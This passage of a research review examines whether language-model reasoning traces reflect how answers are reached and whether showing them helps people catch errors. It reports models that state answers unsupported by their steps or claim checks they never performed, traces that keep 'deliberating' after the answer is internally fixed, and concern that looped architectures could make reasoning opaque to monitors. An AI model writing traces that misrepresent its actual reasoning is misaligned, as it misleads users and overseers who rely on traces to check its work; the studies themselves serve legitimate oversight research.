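Stronger models may also write traces that are harder for a weaker reader to follow. Roytburg and colleagues gave small language models progressively longer portions of 84,396 traces from 12 open models and tested whether the small models could finish the problem. The most accurate of the 12, gpt-oss-120b, had the second least helpful traces. Traces from more accurate models tended weakly to help less (a correlation of −0.39), but Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate and had the most helpful traces. Human readers might rank the models differently.

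### Answers that don't follow from the text

Checking the steps in a trace only works if they lead to the answer. In the counting study, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, the steps did not lead to the answer in 434 of the 697 wrong traces (62%). For example, a model given 37 items to count wrote that it had made several checks and that the total was 36, but it showed no counting.

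The study sorted all 697 traces by the main way in which they failed:

| Kind of failure | Traces |
|---|---|
| Names a number first and then "confirms" it, or describes a method without carrying it out | 104 |
| Counts a list that the model wrote itself, which differs from the user's list | 247 |
| Counts properly but makes a slip, or uses a correct formula with a guessed number | 151 |
| Rechecks until it runs out of tokens, or never delivers the number it found | 195 |

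A reader checking the steps can most easily find a mistake when the model actually counts, for instance if it counts in groups of ten and gets the size of the last group wrong. If the model miscopies a list, every step can look correct unless the reader compares the copy with the original. If the model shows no counting, there is no false step to find, but the missing work is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

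However, missing work isn't a reliable sign that an answer is wrong. Of 80 right answers on lists longer than the models could usually count, 30 also came with no actual counting. One model stopped counting at 93, wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", and was right.

Some providers supplied only a paraphrase of the trace, so some steps may be missing because a summarizer removed them. Counting identical items is also unusual because the model cannot tie a running total to a particular place in the list. The share of unsupported answers may be much lower for problems whose intermediate results are easier to write down.

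### The commitment boundary

Even when the steps do lead to the answer, much of the trace may come after the model has settled on it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces off after each sentence, made the model answer at once, and recorded its confidence. If pᵢ is the confidence after sentence i, the change due to that sentence is

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

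The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest Δᵢ. The text after it hardly changes the answer. The table applies this definition to the earlier train example, with made-up confidence values and an extra "wait" at the end.

| Last sentence before the cut | Forced answer | Confidence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No trace) | 3 h 15 min | 0.10 | |
| From 9:40 to 13:40 is 4 hours. | 4 h | 0.20 | +0.10 |
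| The train arrives 25 minutes before that, so 3 hours 25 minutes. | 3 h 25 min | 0.55 | +0.35 |
| Wait, 4 hours minus 25 minutes is 3 hours 35 minutes. | 3 h 35 min | 0.95 | +0.40 |
| Check: 9:40 plus 3 hours 35 minutes is 13:15. | 3 h 35 min | 0.96 | +0.01 |
| Wait, is 13:15 in the afternoon? Yes. | 3 h 35 min | 0.96 | 0.00 |

The first "wait" corrects the answer and is the commitment boundary. The second changes nothing.

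In gpt-oss-20b's traces, hedging and rechecking were common after the boundary but had almost no effect on the answer. Before the boundary, the model sometimes switched from one favoured answer to another, so a "wait" there can mark a real change. On a set of mathematics problems, traces with these abandoned guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. This difference fits the forking-token explanation of trace length.

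The boundary's position depended mostly on the model. Gemma-4-26B usually reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. A mistake that determined Gemma's answer is therefore most likely to be near the beginning of the trace, and the long run of checks that follows is less reassuring than it looks.

To test whether text after the boundary affects the answer, the researchers altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition problems. The answer stayed the same 95% of the time when the altered numbers came after the boundary, and 61% of the time when they came before it. This comparison is somewhat biased towards finding that the later text is irrelevant, because the model could still see the intact earlier steps when the later numbers were altered. When the researchers altered earlier numbers, they removed everything after the boundary.

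The study does not show that late checks are useless. If a late check overturns an answer, that answer counts as an abandoned guess and the boundary normally moves later, so the method tends to classify successful checks as coming before the boundary. The study also left out problems that the model could solve without a trace.

### Unfaithful traces can still be informative

A trace is faithful if it accurately reflects the computation that produced the answer. If the model's answer is already fixed but the trace reads as though it were still open, the trace is unfaithful in that respect. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured this by training a small program, called a probe, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. They compared the probe with another language model that read only the text.

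On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe could predict the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b long before the text revealed them. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times, although the probe gave the model's eventual answer a probability above 90% from the start. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, the gap between the probe and the text was smaller, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Difficulty mattered in this study, whereas Scalena and colleagues found larger differences between model families.

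Expressions of doubt were still related to the model's internal state. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Steps in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation made up 2.0% of the steps in those traces and 4.5% in the others. In a trace of 50 steps, that is about one such step if the probe's confidence stays high and two otherwise, a difference few readers would notice. The study found no consistent link between when the text expressed doubt and when the probe's confidence changed.

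A word can therefore predict errors even if it plays no part in the computation. Suppose a model has low internal confidence on 200 of 1,000 questions, and gets half of those and 5% of the others wrong. Suppose also that "wait" appears in 60% of the low-confidence traces and 30% of the rest, but has no effect on the answers. Among the 360 answers with a "wait", 72 are wrong, or 20%. Among the 640 without one, 68 are wrong, or about 11%. Answers with a "wait" are nearly twice as likely to be wrong because low confidence makes both the word and errors more common.

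Reasoning traces can reveal mistakes this way only while some of the model's uncertainty appears in the text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes safety experts' concern about looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before writing anything. The experts mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further until models' reasoning was completely opaque, rather than that GPT-6 Astra's own reasoning had become harder to monitor.

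### Which steps influenced which

People may also misread how the parts of a trace are connected. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on school mathematics problems. They removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they treated it as dependent on the removed sentence. Eighty English-speaking graduates then answered 50 questions by choosing which of four earlier sentences a later one depended on.

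Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither a technical background nor more time on a question made a clear difference. The most popular choice was right on only about 40% of questions. Scores were higher for DeepSeek-R1's traces (38%) than for Qwen's (21%, below chance).

One question shows why the task is so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his total weekly distance. The later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that remark the model would have started its next sentence differently. Another option restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but is incorrect.

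The arithmetic does not depend on that remark. Levy and colleagues tested whether people can tell what led a model to write a sentence, not whether they can tell if a conclusion follows from its premises. The models also solved every problem correctly, so participants had no wrong answers to catch. The result is a good reason not to read a trace as a record of how the model reached its answer, but it does not show how well people can check the written argument.

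## Whether seeing the reasoning helps people catch wrong answers

Several experiments compare people who see only an AI's answers with people who also see reasoning. Only two of the experiments below showed people a model's raw trace. The others showed summaries or explanations written for the reader, which are closer to what most commercial products show.

### Judging exam answers with and without a trace

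Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could follow a solution but rarely produce one, so they recruited high-school graduates online. Each participant judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong, to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents per correct judgement.

The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five displays:

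- the answer alone
- the answer with DeepSeek-R1's full trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace, written by GPT-4o-mini
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, in which another model, DeepSeek V3, argued that the answer was right
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek V3 argued both for and against it.

The table below lists the acceptance rates from the paper. The last two columns show sensitivity (d') and the general tendency to accept (c), both calculated from those rates. A more negative c means accepting more readily.

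| Display | Correct acceptance | False acceptance | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the trace accepted 14.6 percentage points more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and 0.2 points fewer wrong ones. This suggests that the trace helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Palod and colleagues instead conclude that traces are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that people accept more answers when they see a trace, whether or not the answers are right. If the trace had only made people readier to accept answers, those who saw it would have accepted about 68% of the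 right answers and 62% of the wrong ones.

People accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones when they saw the two-sided explanation, the summary or the full trace than when they saw the answer alone, though the full trace's advantage on wrong answers was negligible. However, the paper says that only the two-sided explanation improved both.

The conclusion is partly right, because people accepted answers more readily with the trace. They also caught no more errors with it, and still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The trace may have given people some information about which answers were wrong while also making them more trusting in general. These two effects would have cancelled out for wrong answers and added up for right ones.

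These results could still be due to chance. Each rate comes from about 100 judgements. Even if those were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in d' between the trace and the answer alone would run from about −0.1 to 0.9. They are not independent, because each person made eight of them. All participants also saw the same four problems, plus four drawn at random. Two of the shared problems had wrong answers and account for half of all judgements of wrong answers, so one trace with an obvious mistake could have shifted the result a lot. The study would have needed at least 80 people per display to detect a difference of this size reliably.

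### Two-sided explanations

The two-sided display imitates peer review, in which reviewers list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and an editor weighs them. Of the five displays, people accepted wrong answers least often with this one, and their general tendency to accept answers was the same as when they saw only the answer.

It did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones any better than the raw trace did. The d' values were 0.54 and 0.57, and both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. The main difference was that people who saw the trace were more willing to accept answers.

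Which display is better therefore depends on how accurate the model is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a model were right 90% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would judge 72% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with the two-sided explanation. But if accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one, the two-sided explanation is better.

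### Problems people thought they could solve

Before seeing each AI answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. This table shows how many of their judgements were correct.

| Participant's view of the problem | Answer alone | Full trace | Summary | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
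| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Cannot solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

People who could not solve the problem did no better than chance when they saw only the answer, and about 12 points better when they also saw the trace. People who said they knew the answer did worse with the trace than without it, perhaps because they abandoned a correct view after reading it. This second result is fragile. The researchers chose participants who could rarely solve such problems, so it probably rests on few judgements.

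### Traces that people found unhelpful

Participants also said whether the text helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said the raw trace helped in 56.5% of cases, the lowest rate for any display. The one-sided explanation had the highest rate, 83.0%, although a different model wrote it afterwards and it had no connection with how DeepSeek-R1 reached the answer.

People who found a trace unhelpful accepted far fewer answers (36%, against 87%) and made more correct judgements (67%, against 56%). The published percentages are detailed enough to work out the counts behind them:

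| Display and rating | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) | 0.20 |
| Trace, unhelpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) | 0.82 |
| Summary, helpful | 55 of 66 (83%) | 44 of 62 (71%) | 0.41 |
| Summary, unhelpful | 11 of 34 (32%) | 7 of 38 (18%) | 0.44 |
| Two-sided, helpful | 53 of 73 (73%) | 30 of 66 (45%) | 0.72 |
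| Two-sided, unhelpful | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 0.05 |

When people disliked a trace, they rejected more than three quarters of the wrong answers but still accepted about half of the right ones. At first sight, this suggests that they noticed real signs of error in those traces.

The helpfulness rating barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Of the answers with traces rated unhelpful, 56% were wrong, compared with 45% of those with traces rated helpful, and a difference that small could easily be chance. So anyone who rejected every answer with an unhelpful trace would gain little.

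The order of the questions also matters, because participants judged the answer before they rated the text. Someone who spotted a mistake in the trace would reject the answer and then call the trace unhelpful. The low rating would then be a result of catching the error and would not explain how they caught it.

The pattern differed for the other displays. With summaries, people who found the text unhelpful accepted fewer answers but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With two-sided explanations, people were better at this when they found the text *helpful*.

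Palod and colleagues did not relate the ratings to the length or wording of the traces, so we can't tell from their data what people disliked. People may have been put off by long or rambling text, which would have been a real cue, since wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1 tend to come with longer traces. They may also have disliked traces they could not follow, whether the answer was right or wrong.

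### Solving problems with a chatbot

Most people who use an AI system at work have some idea of the answer. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, studied a situation closer to this. They asked 559 US adults to answer ten logical-reasoning questions like those in the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with a chatbot next to the questions. Participants had to consult the chatbot at least once per question and then choose their own answer. The researchers chose questions so that the chatbot was right on five of the ten.

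| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Model | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-5 |
| Questions answered correctly | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| AUROC of participants' confidence | 0.586 | 0.562 | 0.587 |

The researchers predicted that both kinds of reasoning would improve scores. Neither did, and people who saw the full trace got 0.72 fewer questions right than people who saw only the answer. Both groups that saw reasoning trusted the AI more.

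Participants in every group greatly overestimated their scores, and those who saw the full trace did so most, by 2.44 questions. The AUROC in the last row measures how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. It was a little above 0.5 in all three groups, with no significant difference between them, so seeing the reasoning did not help people notice when they had gone wrong.

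People who said that they plan, monitor and check their work with AI overestimated themselves slightly more than others. The correlation is weak (0.18), but it suggests that people's own reports are a poor measure of how carefully they use AI.

### Confounds in the full-trace result

The drop in scores with the full trace is the hardest result to interpret, because that group used a different model. GPT-5's raw traces are hidden, so the researchers used the smaller gpt-oss-20b instead. They matched the two models on how many of the ten questions they got right, but the models may still differ in how clearly they write and what kinds of mistakes they make. Participants could also ask follow-up questions, which GPT-5 may have answered better.

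The display also differed, because the full trace came with the final answer hidden until the participant pressed a button. Fernandes and colleagues added this step to encourage people to think for themselves before seeing the answer, and argue that it should have made the full trace look better. That is plausible, but people who never pressed the button may have missed some right answers.

The score also combines two things that this report keeps apart. With five right and five wrong AI answers,

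score / 5 = share of right AI answers adopted + share of wrong AI answers corrected

The share of the AI's right answers that people adopted plus the share of its wrong answers that they corrected is about 1.24 for the answer-only group and 1.09 for the full-trace group. The average scores could mean either that the trace made people worse at catching errors or that it put them off good advice. If both groups adopted 95% of the right answers, then the answer-only group corrected 29% of the wrong ones and the full-trace group only 14%. If both groups instead corrected 29% of the wrong answers, then the full-trace group adopted only 81% of the right ones, compared with 95% in the answer-only group.

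Participants' descriptions of what they did slightly support the first explanation. In the full-trace group, 35% mostly took their answers from the chatbot, compared with 28% in the summary group. In the full-trace group, 21% worked out an answer first, then compared it with the model's reasoning, compared with 29% in the summary group. Another 10% found the trace too long or confusing, and some of them asked the chatbot to shorten it.

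The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is much cleaner, because both groups used GPT-5 and saw its answer straight away. Their scores differ by 0.07 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.37 to 0.23, so the summary improved the average score on these questions by at most about a quarter of a question out of ten. In this comparison, people who saw the summary trusted the system more, by 0.22 points on the five-point scale, without getting better results.

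Fernandes and colleagues also examined why people overestimated their scores. Both groups that saw reasoning rated the chatbot as more interesting and exciting to use, and people who gave higher ratings overestimated their scores more. Once the researchers controlled for these ratings, trust no longer significantly predicted overestimation. They suggest that fluent, engaging text makes people feel they have understood the problem. However, the trust and enjoyment ratings were closely correlated, and the researchers did not vary either one directly.

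### When people know something the AI doesn't

Users can sometimes catch an error without checking the reasoning, because they know something the AI was never told. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether visible reasoning makes people neglect such knowledge.

The 752 participants played hiring managers. For each candidate, they saw ratings of education and experience, made a decision with the help of ten past cases, and then saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, after which they could change their decision. After 20 candidates, the researchers added a third rating, for personality fit, and told participants that the AI could not see it. The formula that determined the right decision gave personality more weight than either of the other ratings.

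One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. The others saw a brief or an extensive version of its reasoning.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, first 20 candidates | Agreement, last 20 | Rise in accuracy between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Everyone relied less on the AI once they had information it lacked, but people who saw its reasoning reduced their reliance less. In the last 20 rounds, the difference was about four percentage points, or slightly less than one extra decision per person that agreed with the AI. The length of the reasoning barely affected how often people agreed with the AI.

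The smaller rise in accuracy from the first half to the second is partly due to a higher starting point. Chen and colleagues say that reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first half, when following the AI was usually sensible. The higher agreement in the second half is more direct evidence that people gave their own information too little weight, although agreement alone doesn't show whether the recommendations they followed were wrong.

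The experiment also provides little evidence about raw traces, because participants never saw one. The researchers found Gemini's reasoning too long to use, so they had a language model rewrite it. They asked for three reasons supporting the final decision in the extensive version, and for a single line of argument and a "clear and unambiguous" decision in the brief one. This rewriting probably removed any hesitation that might have warned a reader. The resulting texts were much more like the one-sided explanations in the exam experiment than like raw traces, and those explanations also made people more willing to accept answers.

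### An experiment in which explanations helped

Explanations sometimes help people catch errors. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 science and engineering students ten law-school-test questions and paid them for each correct answer. The AI was right on six of the questions. One group of 20 students saw only the AI's answer. The other three groups, also of 20, saw the answer with either a short explanation written by GPT-5, an explanation written by a human expert, or the probability that the model gave to each option.

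| Shown with the AI's answer | Adopted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | All questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

With GPT-5's explanation, students adopted more of the right answers and also corrected more of the wrong ones. Theirs was the only group to score higher than the AI's own 60%. It still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. (These figures do not give a d', because a student who rejected the AI's wrong answer and then chose another wrong one doesn't count as having corrected it.)

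The groups are small, but the difference in overall accuracy is large enough to take seriously. The difference in corrected errors, 38 out of 80 against 22 out of 80, is suggestive. The paper reports the same test statistic for corrected errors as for overall accuracy, which is probably a copying mistake.

The contrast with Fernandes and colleagues is puzzling, since both teams used GPT-5 and the same kind of question. Incentives could matter, because Cohen and colleagues paid students for right answers, while Fernandes and colleagues promised a bonus for accurately estimating one's own score. The texts also differed, and an explanation written to justify an answer may set out the argument more clearly than a summary of the model's reasoning, and so be easier to check against the question. With only 20 students per group, a few unusually able or careful students could also have widened the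 gap.

Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit for visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 100 students attempted ten puzzles, and the AI got six right. Students who saw an explanation from Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected only 16% of the wrong answers. This was the lowest rate of any group that used the AI, but the differences between those groups were not statistically significant.

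In another experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle before seeing the AI's answer, again after seeing it, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but the explanation didn't raise it further (48.8%). Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66 at first and 3.61 after the AI's answer, and the explanation raised it to 3.81.

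The difference may arise partly because a law-school question and its explanation are both text, so a reader can compare them line by line. A reader checking a verbal description of a visual pattern has to translate it back into shapes first. But the models also differed, and GPT-5 may have written better explanations than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Doctors

Experts should be better able to catch a faulty argument. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and a short description. Some worked alone, and others saw a suggestion from GPT-4 in one of several formats. Radiologists who saw a step-by-step explanation were correct 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw a suggestion with little or no explanation.

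Spitzer and colleagues attribute this partly to radiologists spotting the model's errors, but their figures do not support that. Radiologists followed 30.4% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when it explained its steps. Without the steps, they followed 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the brief explanation they saw was correct. The steps seem to have helped mainly when the AI was right, because radiologists followed 91% to 94% of its right diagnoses with the steps and 81% to 90% without. Similarly, people who saw raw traces on exam problems accepted more right answers but caught no more wrong ones.

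Some of the advantage came from GPT-4's own accuracy, which was 80% when it worked through the cases step by step and 75% otherwise. The benefit remained significant after a statistical adjustment for this difference. It was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases on which GPT-4 did equally well in every format, though they point out that this also removes cases in which the format could matter most.

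A convincing argument can even make errors harder to catch. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with suggestions from OpenAI models, and the researchers rated the quality of each model's rationale. Higher quality was associated with 71% higher odds of accepting a wrong suggestion, but only 21% lower odds of rejecting a right one. In one case, the model suggested the wrong tumour with a rationale rated four out of five, and four of five readers accepted the suggestion. Readers with more expertise had about half the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

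The researchers did not assign good and bad rationales at random, so these figures show an association. A model may write its best rationales for a wrong diagnosis when that diagnosis looks likely, and doctors might have chosen it even without the rationale.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a similar danger with citations. They showed 46 dermatology physicians an AI's answers with sources. The AI was right 93% of the time when a source seemed to support its answer and 66% of the time when none did, so apparent support was a valid cue. But when a physician had been right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, and in only 8 of 23 where one did.

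Any imperfect cue can make some wrong answers harder to catch. A user who has learned that short, confident traces usually come with right answers will be less likely to question a wrong answer that has one.

### Why the studies disagree

The next table compares the main experiments. The last column gives the effect of showing people reasoning or an explanation, compared with showing only the AI's answer.

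| Experiment | Could people check the answer? | How often the AI was wrong | Text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues | Rarely | 50% | Raw trace | Accepted more right answers and as many wrong ones |
| Fernandes and colleagues, full trace | Sometimes | 50% | Raw trace from another model | Lower scores, more trust |
| Fernandes and colleagues, summary | Sometimes | 50% | Summary | Same scores, more trust |
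| Chen and colleagues | Partly, with information the AI lacked | Less often than unaided people at first, more often later | Rewritten reasoning | More agreement with the AI |
| Cohen and colleagues, law questions | Sometimes | 40% | Short explanation | Adopted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones |
| Cohen and colleagues, visual puzzles | Rarely | 40% | Short explanation | No clear gain in accuracy |
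| Spitzer and colleagues | Often | 20% to 25% | Step-by-step explanation | Followed more right advice and about as much wrong advice |

The most consistent result is that people agree with the AI more when they see its reasoning. Results vary on whether they also catch more errors. The only clear improvement was on the law questions in Cohen and colleagues' study, and that experiment used short explanations, not reasoning traces.

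Being able to check the answer doesn't explain the pattern by itself, and neither does having a view of one's own. The students who answered law questions had their own views, and explanations still helped them a great deal. Some other results fit the idea that a trace helps people who have nothing else to go on and distracts people who already have a view. In the exam experiment, people who could not solve a problem judged better with the trace, while people who thought they knew the answer judged worse. The lower scores in the full-trace group and the neglected personality ratings in the hiring task also fit this idea.

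The choice of measure matters at least as much. If Palod and colleagues had reported only trust, or only how many answers people accepted, the trace would look purely persuasive. If they had reported only the share of correct judgements, it would look as good as the two-sided explanation. Fernandes and colleagues measured final scores, which don't distinguish accepting wrong answers from rejecting right ones. An experiment could settle much of the disagreement by showing people raw traces on law questions and recording separately how often they accept right and wrong answers.

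None of these experiments tests whether people treat a long or hesitant trace as a warning. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) varies the length of responses, and *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) varies the tone of the reasoning. Lim and colleagues vary the layout to see which formats make planted errors easier to find.

The AI was also wrong far more often in most of these experiments than a good commercial model is on everyday questions. A high error rate lets researchers study wrong answers with fewer participants. With eight answers per person and a model that is wrong 5% of the time, Palod and colleagues would have needed 250 people per display, instead of 25, to collect 100 judgements of wrong answers. But frequent errors also give people reason to read critically, whereas someone who has seen 50 right answers in a row may barely glance at the next trace. Real users may therefore get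 less benefit from a trace than these participants did.

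## How people interpret length, waiting time and tone

Several experiments have tested how people respond to differences in length, waiting time or wording, but most used short explanations instead of raw traces. The table compares their results with what each cue usually means for a reasoning model.

| Cue | What it usually means | How people tend to take it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer text | A longer trace makes an error more likely | More convincing |
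| Longer wait | An error is more likely, if the wait comes from a longer trace | More thoughtful, or no difference |
| More hedging | An error is somewhat more likely | Less convincing |

People seem to read hedging in the right direction and length in the wrong one.

### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States how likely an AI's answers to academic and trivia questions were to be right. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in January 2025, according to UC Irvine (2025).

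Of these participants, 179 saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The third kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The researchers varied length independently of whether the answer was right, so a longer explanation was not evidence that the answer was right.

Participants were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and most confident when the explanation was long. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their confidence was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test favoured no difference.

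Both figures are close to chance, partly because the researchers also varied how sure the text sounded, regardless of whether the answer was right. Other participants, who read the models' ordinary explanations, reached about 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers reached 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out much of the information about likely errors that those probabilities contained.

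Most participants had little else to judge the answers by. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the same answer as the AI 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, theirs was right 33% of the time and the AI's was right 39%.

Explanations can also make people overconfident about what a model will do next. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Their average confidence was 3.21 out of 5 without the model's explanations and 4.38 with them, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

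*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* tested whether an answer's length affects how many errors people catch. In it, 24 professionals judged 15 of GPT-5's answers to critical-thinking questions, each with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had planted errors in seven of the answers by changing the conclusion but not the reasoning. They sorted the answers into three groups by length. The acceptance rates below are the study's statistical estimates, and the d' values are calculated from them.

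| Length | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 71.5% | 75.5% | −0.12 |
| Medium | 81.1% | 45.8% | 0.99 |
| Long | 79.5% | 69.3% | 0.32 |

People did best with medium-length answers, perhaps because short ones gave them too little to check and long ones took too much effort. However, the seven wrong answers were split among three length groups, so each group had only two or three, and one obvious error could explain this result. The longest answer was only 150 words, a small fraction of a typical trace.

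Longer answers also get more votes. On compar:IA, a French government website, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed 80,205 of these votes. For the same pair of models, an answer was about ten percentage points more likely to be chosen when it was twice as long as the other than when both were the same length. This is weaker evidence that readers are making a mistake, because a longer answer may be more useful.

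Longer reasoning traces tend to lead to wrong answers more often, which *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) confirmed by comparing ten models' attempts at the same questions. It also found that long failed attempts within a trace bias what the model tries next, even after it backtracks. A mistake can therefore still affect the answer after the model abandons that approach, though a reader might assume it no longer matters.

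### Effort and ease of reading

People may prefer longer text partly because they judge work by the effort behind it. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment by Kruger and colleagues in which people rated two paintings by the same artist. Participants preferred whichever painting the researchers said had taken 18 hours rather than four.

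Applying the same rule to a reasoning model is natural, but the comparison with people is misleading about errors. On the H-ARC grid puzzles, Wang found that five reasoning models tended to write longer traces on puzzles that took people longer, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. However, the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones, while people's were not.

Another possible reason is processing fluency, which is how easily people take in information. On this account, text that is easy to read feels true. A long, well-organised explanation is easy to read and also a sign of effort, so both accounts predict that people will believe it.

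The two accounts make opposite predictions about a raw trace that backtracks and repeats itself, because it shows a lot of effort but is hard to read. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who tried to find errors in traces complained that they were too long and repetitive. They also struggled to connect premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or branched off. If such traces feel less true, people may, without knowing why, distrust the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

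A thought summary would remove this accidental warning by making every trace easy to read. Two results from the previous section fit this idea. People accepted far fewer answers when they found the trace unhelpful, and people who enjoyed using the chatbot more also overestimated their scores more. But neither study tests the fluency account directly, because neither measured how easy the text was to read.

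Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a more direct test, in which Zhou and colleagues showed people the same AI-written texts at different speeds. People gave the highest ratings for both quality and comfort when the text appeared slightly faster than average reading speed. The effect was small, and the experiment didn't test whether clearer writing has a similar effect. A better test for traces would be to make the same reasoning easier or harder to follow without changing its length, then measure whether people accept more right answers, more wrong ones, or both.

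### Waiting for an answer

A user who cannot see the trace may still notice how long the model takes. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues had 240 people in the United States use GPT-4o for three tasks, such as writing a slogan or improving a reply to a friend. Each participant waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before every answer began, and the text then appeared at the same speed for everyone. The delay was artificial, so it was unrelated to the quality of the answer.

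People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 out of 7, compared with 6.09 for those who waited 9 seconds and 6.11 for those who waited 20. The 2-second group also found the answers less useful than the 9-second group did. Trustworthiness ratings did not differ significantly.

Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 45% said it had little or no effect on them. Another 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and 14% suspected a technical problem, especially after the longest waits. Slogans aren't right or wrong in the way exam answers are, so the experiment doesn't show whether a delay makes people accept more errors.

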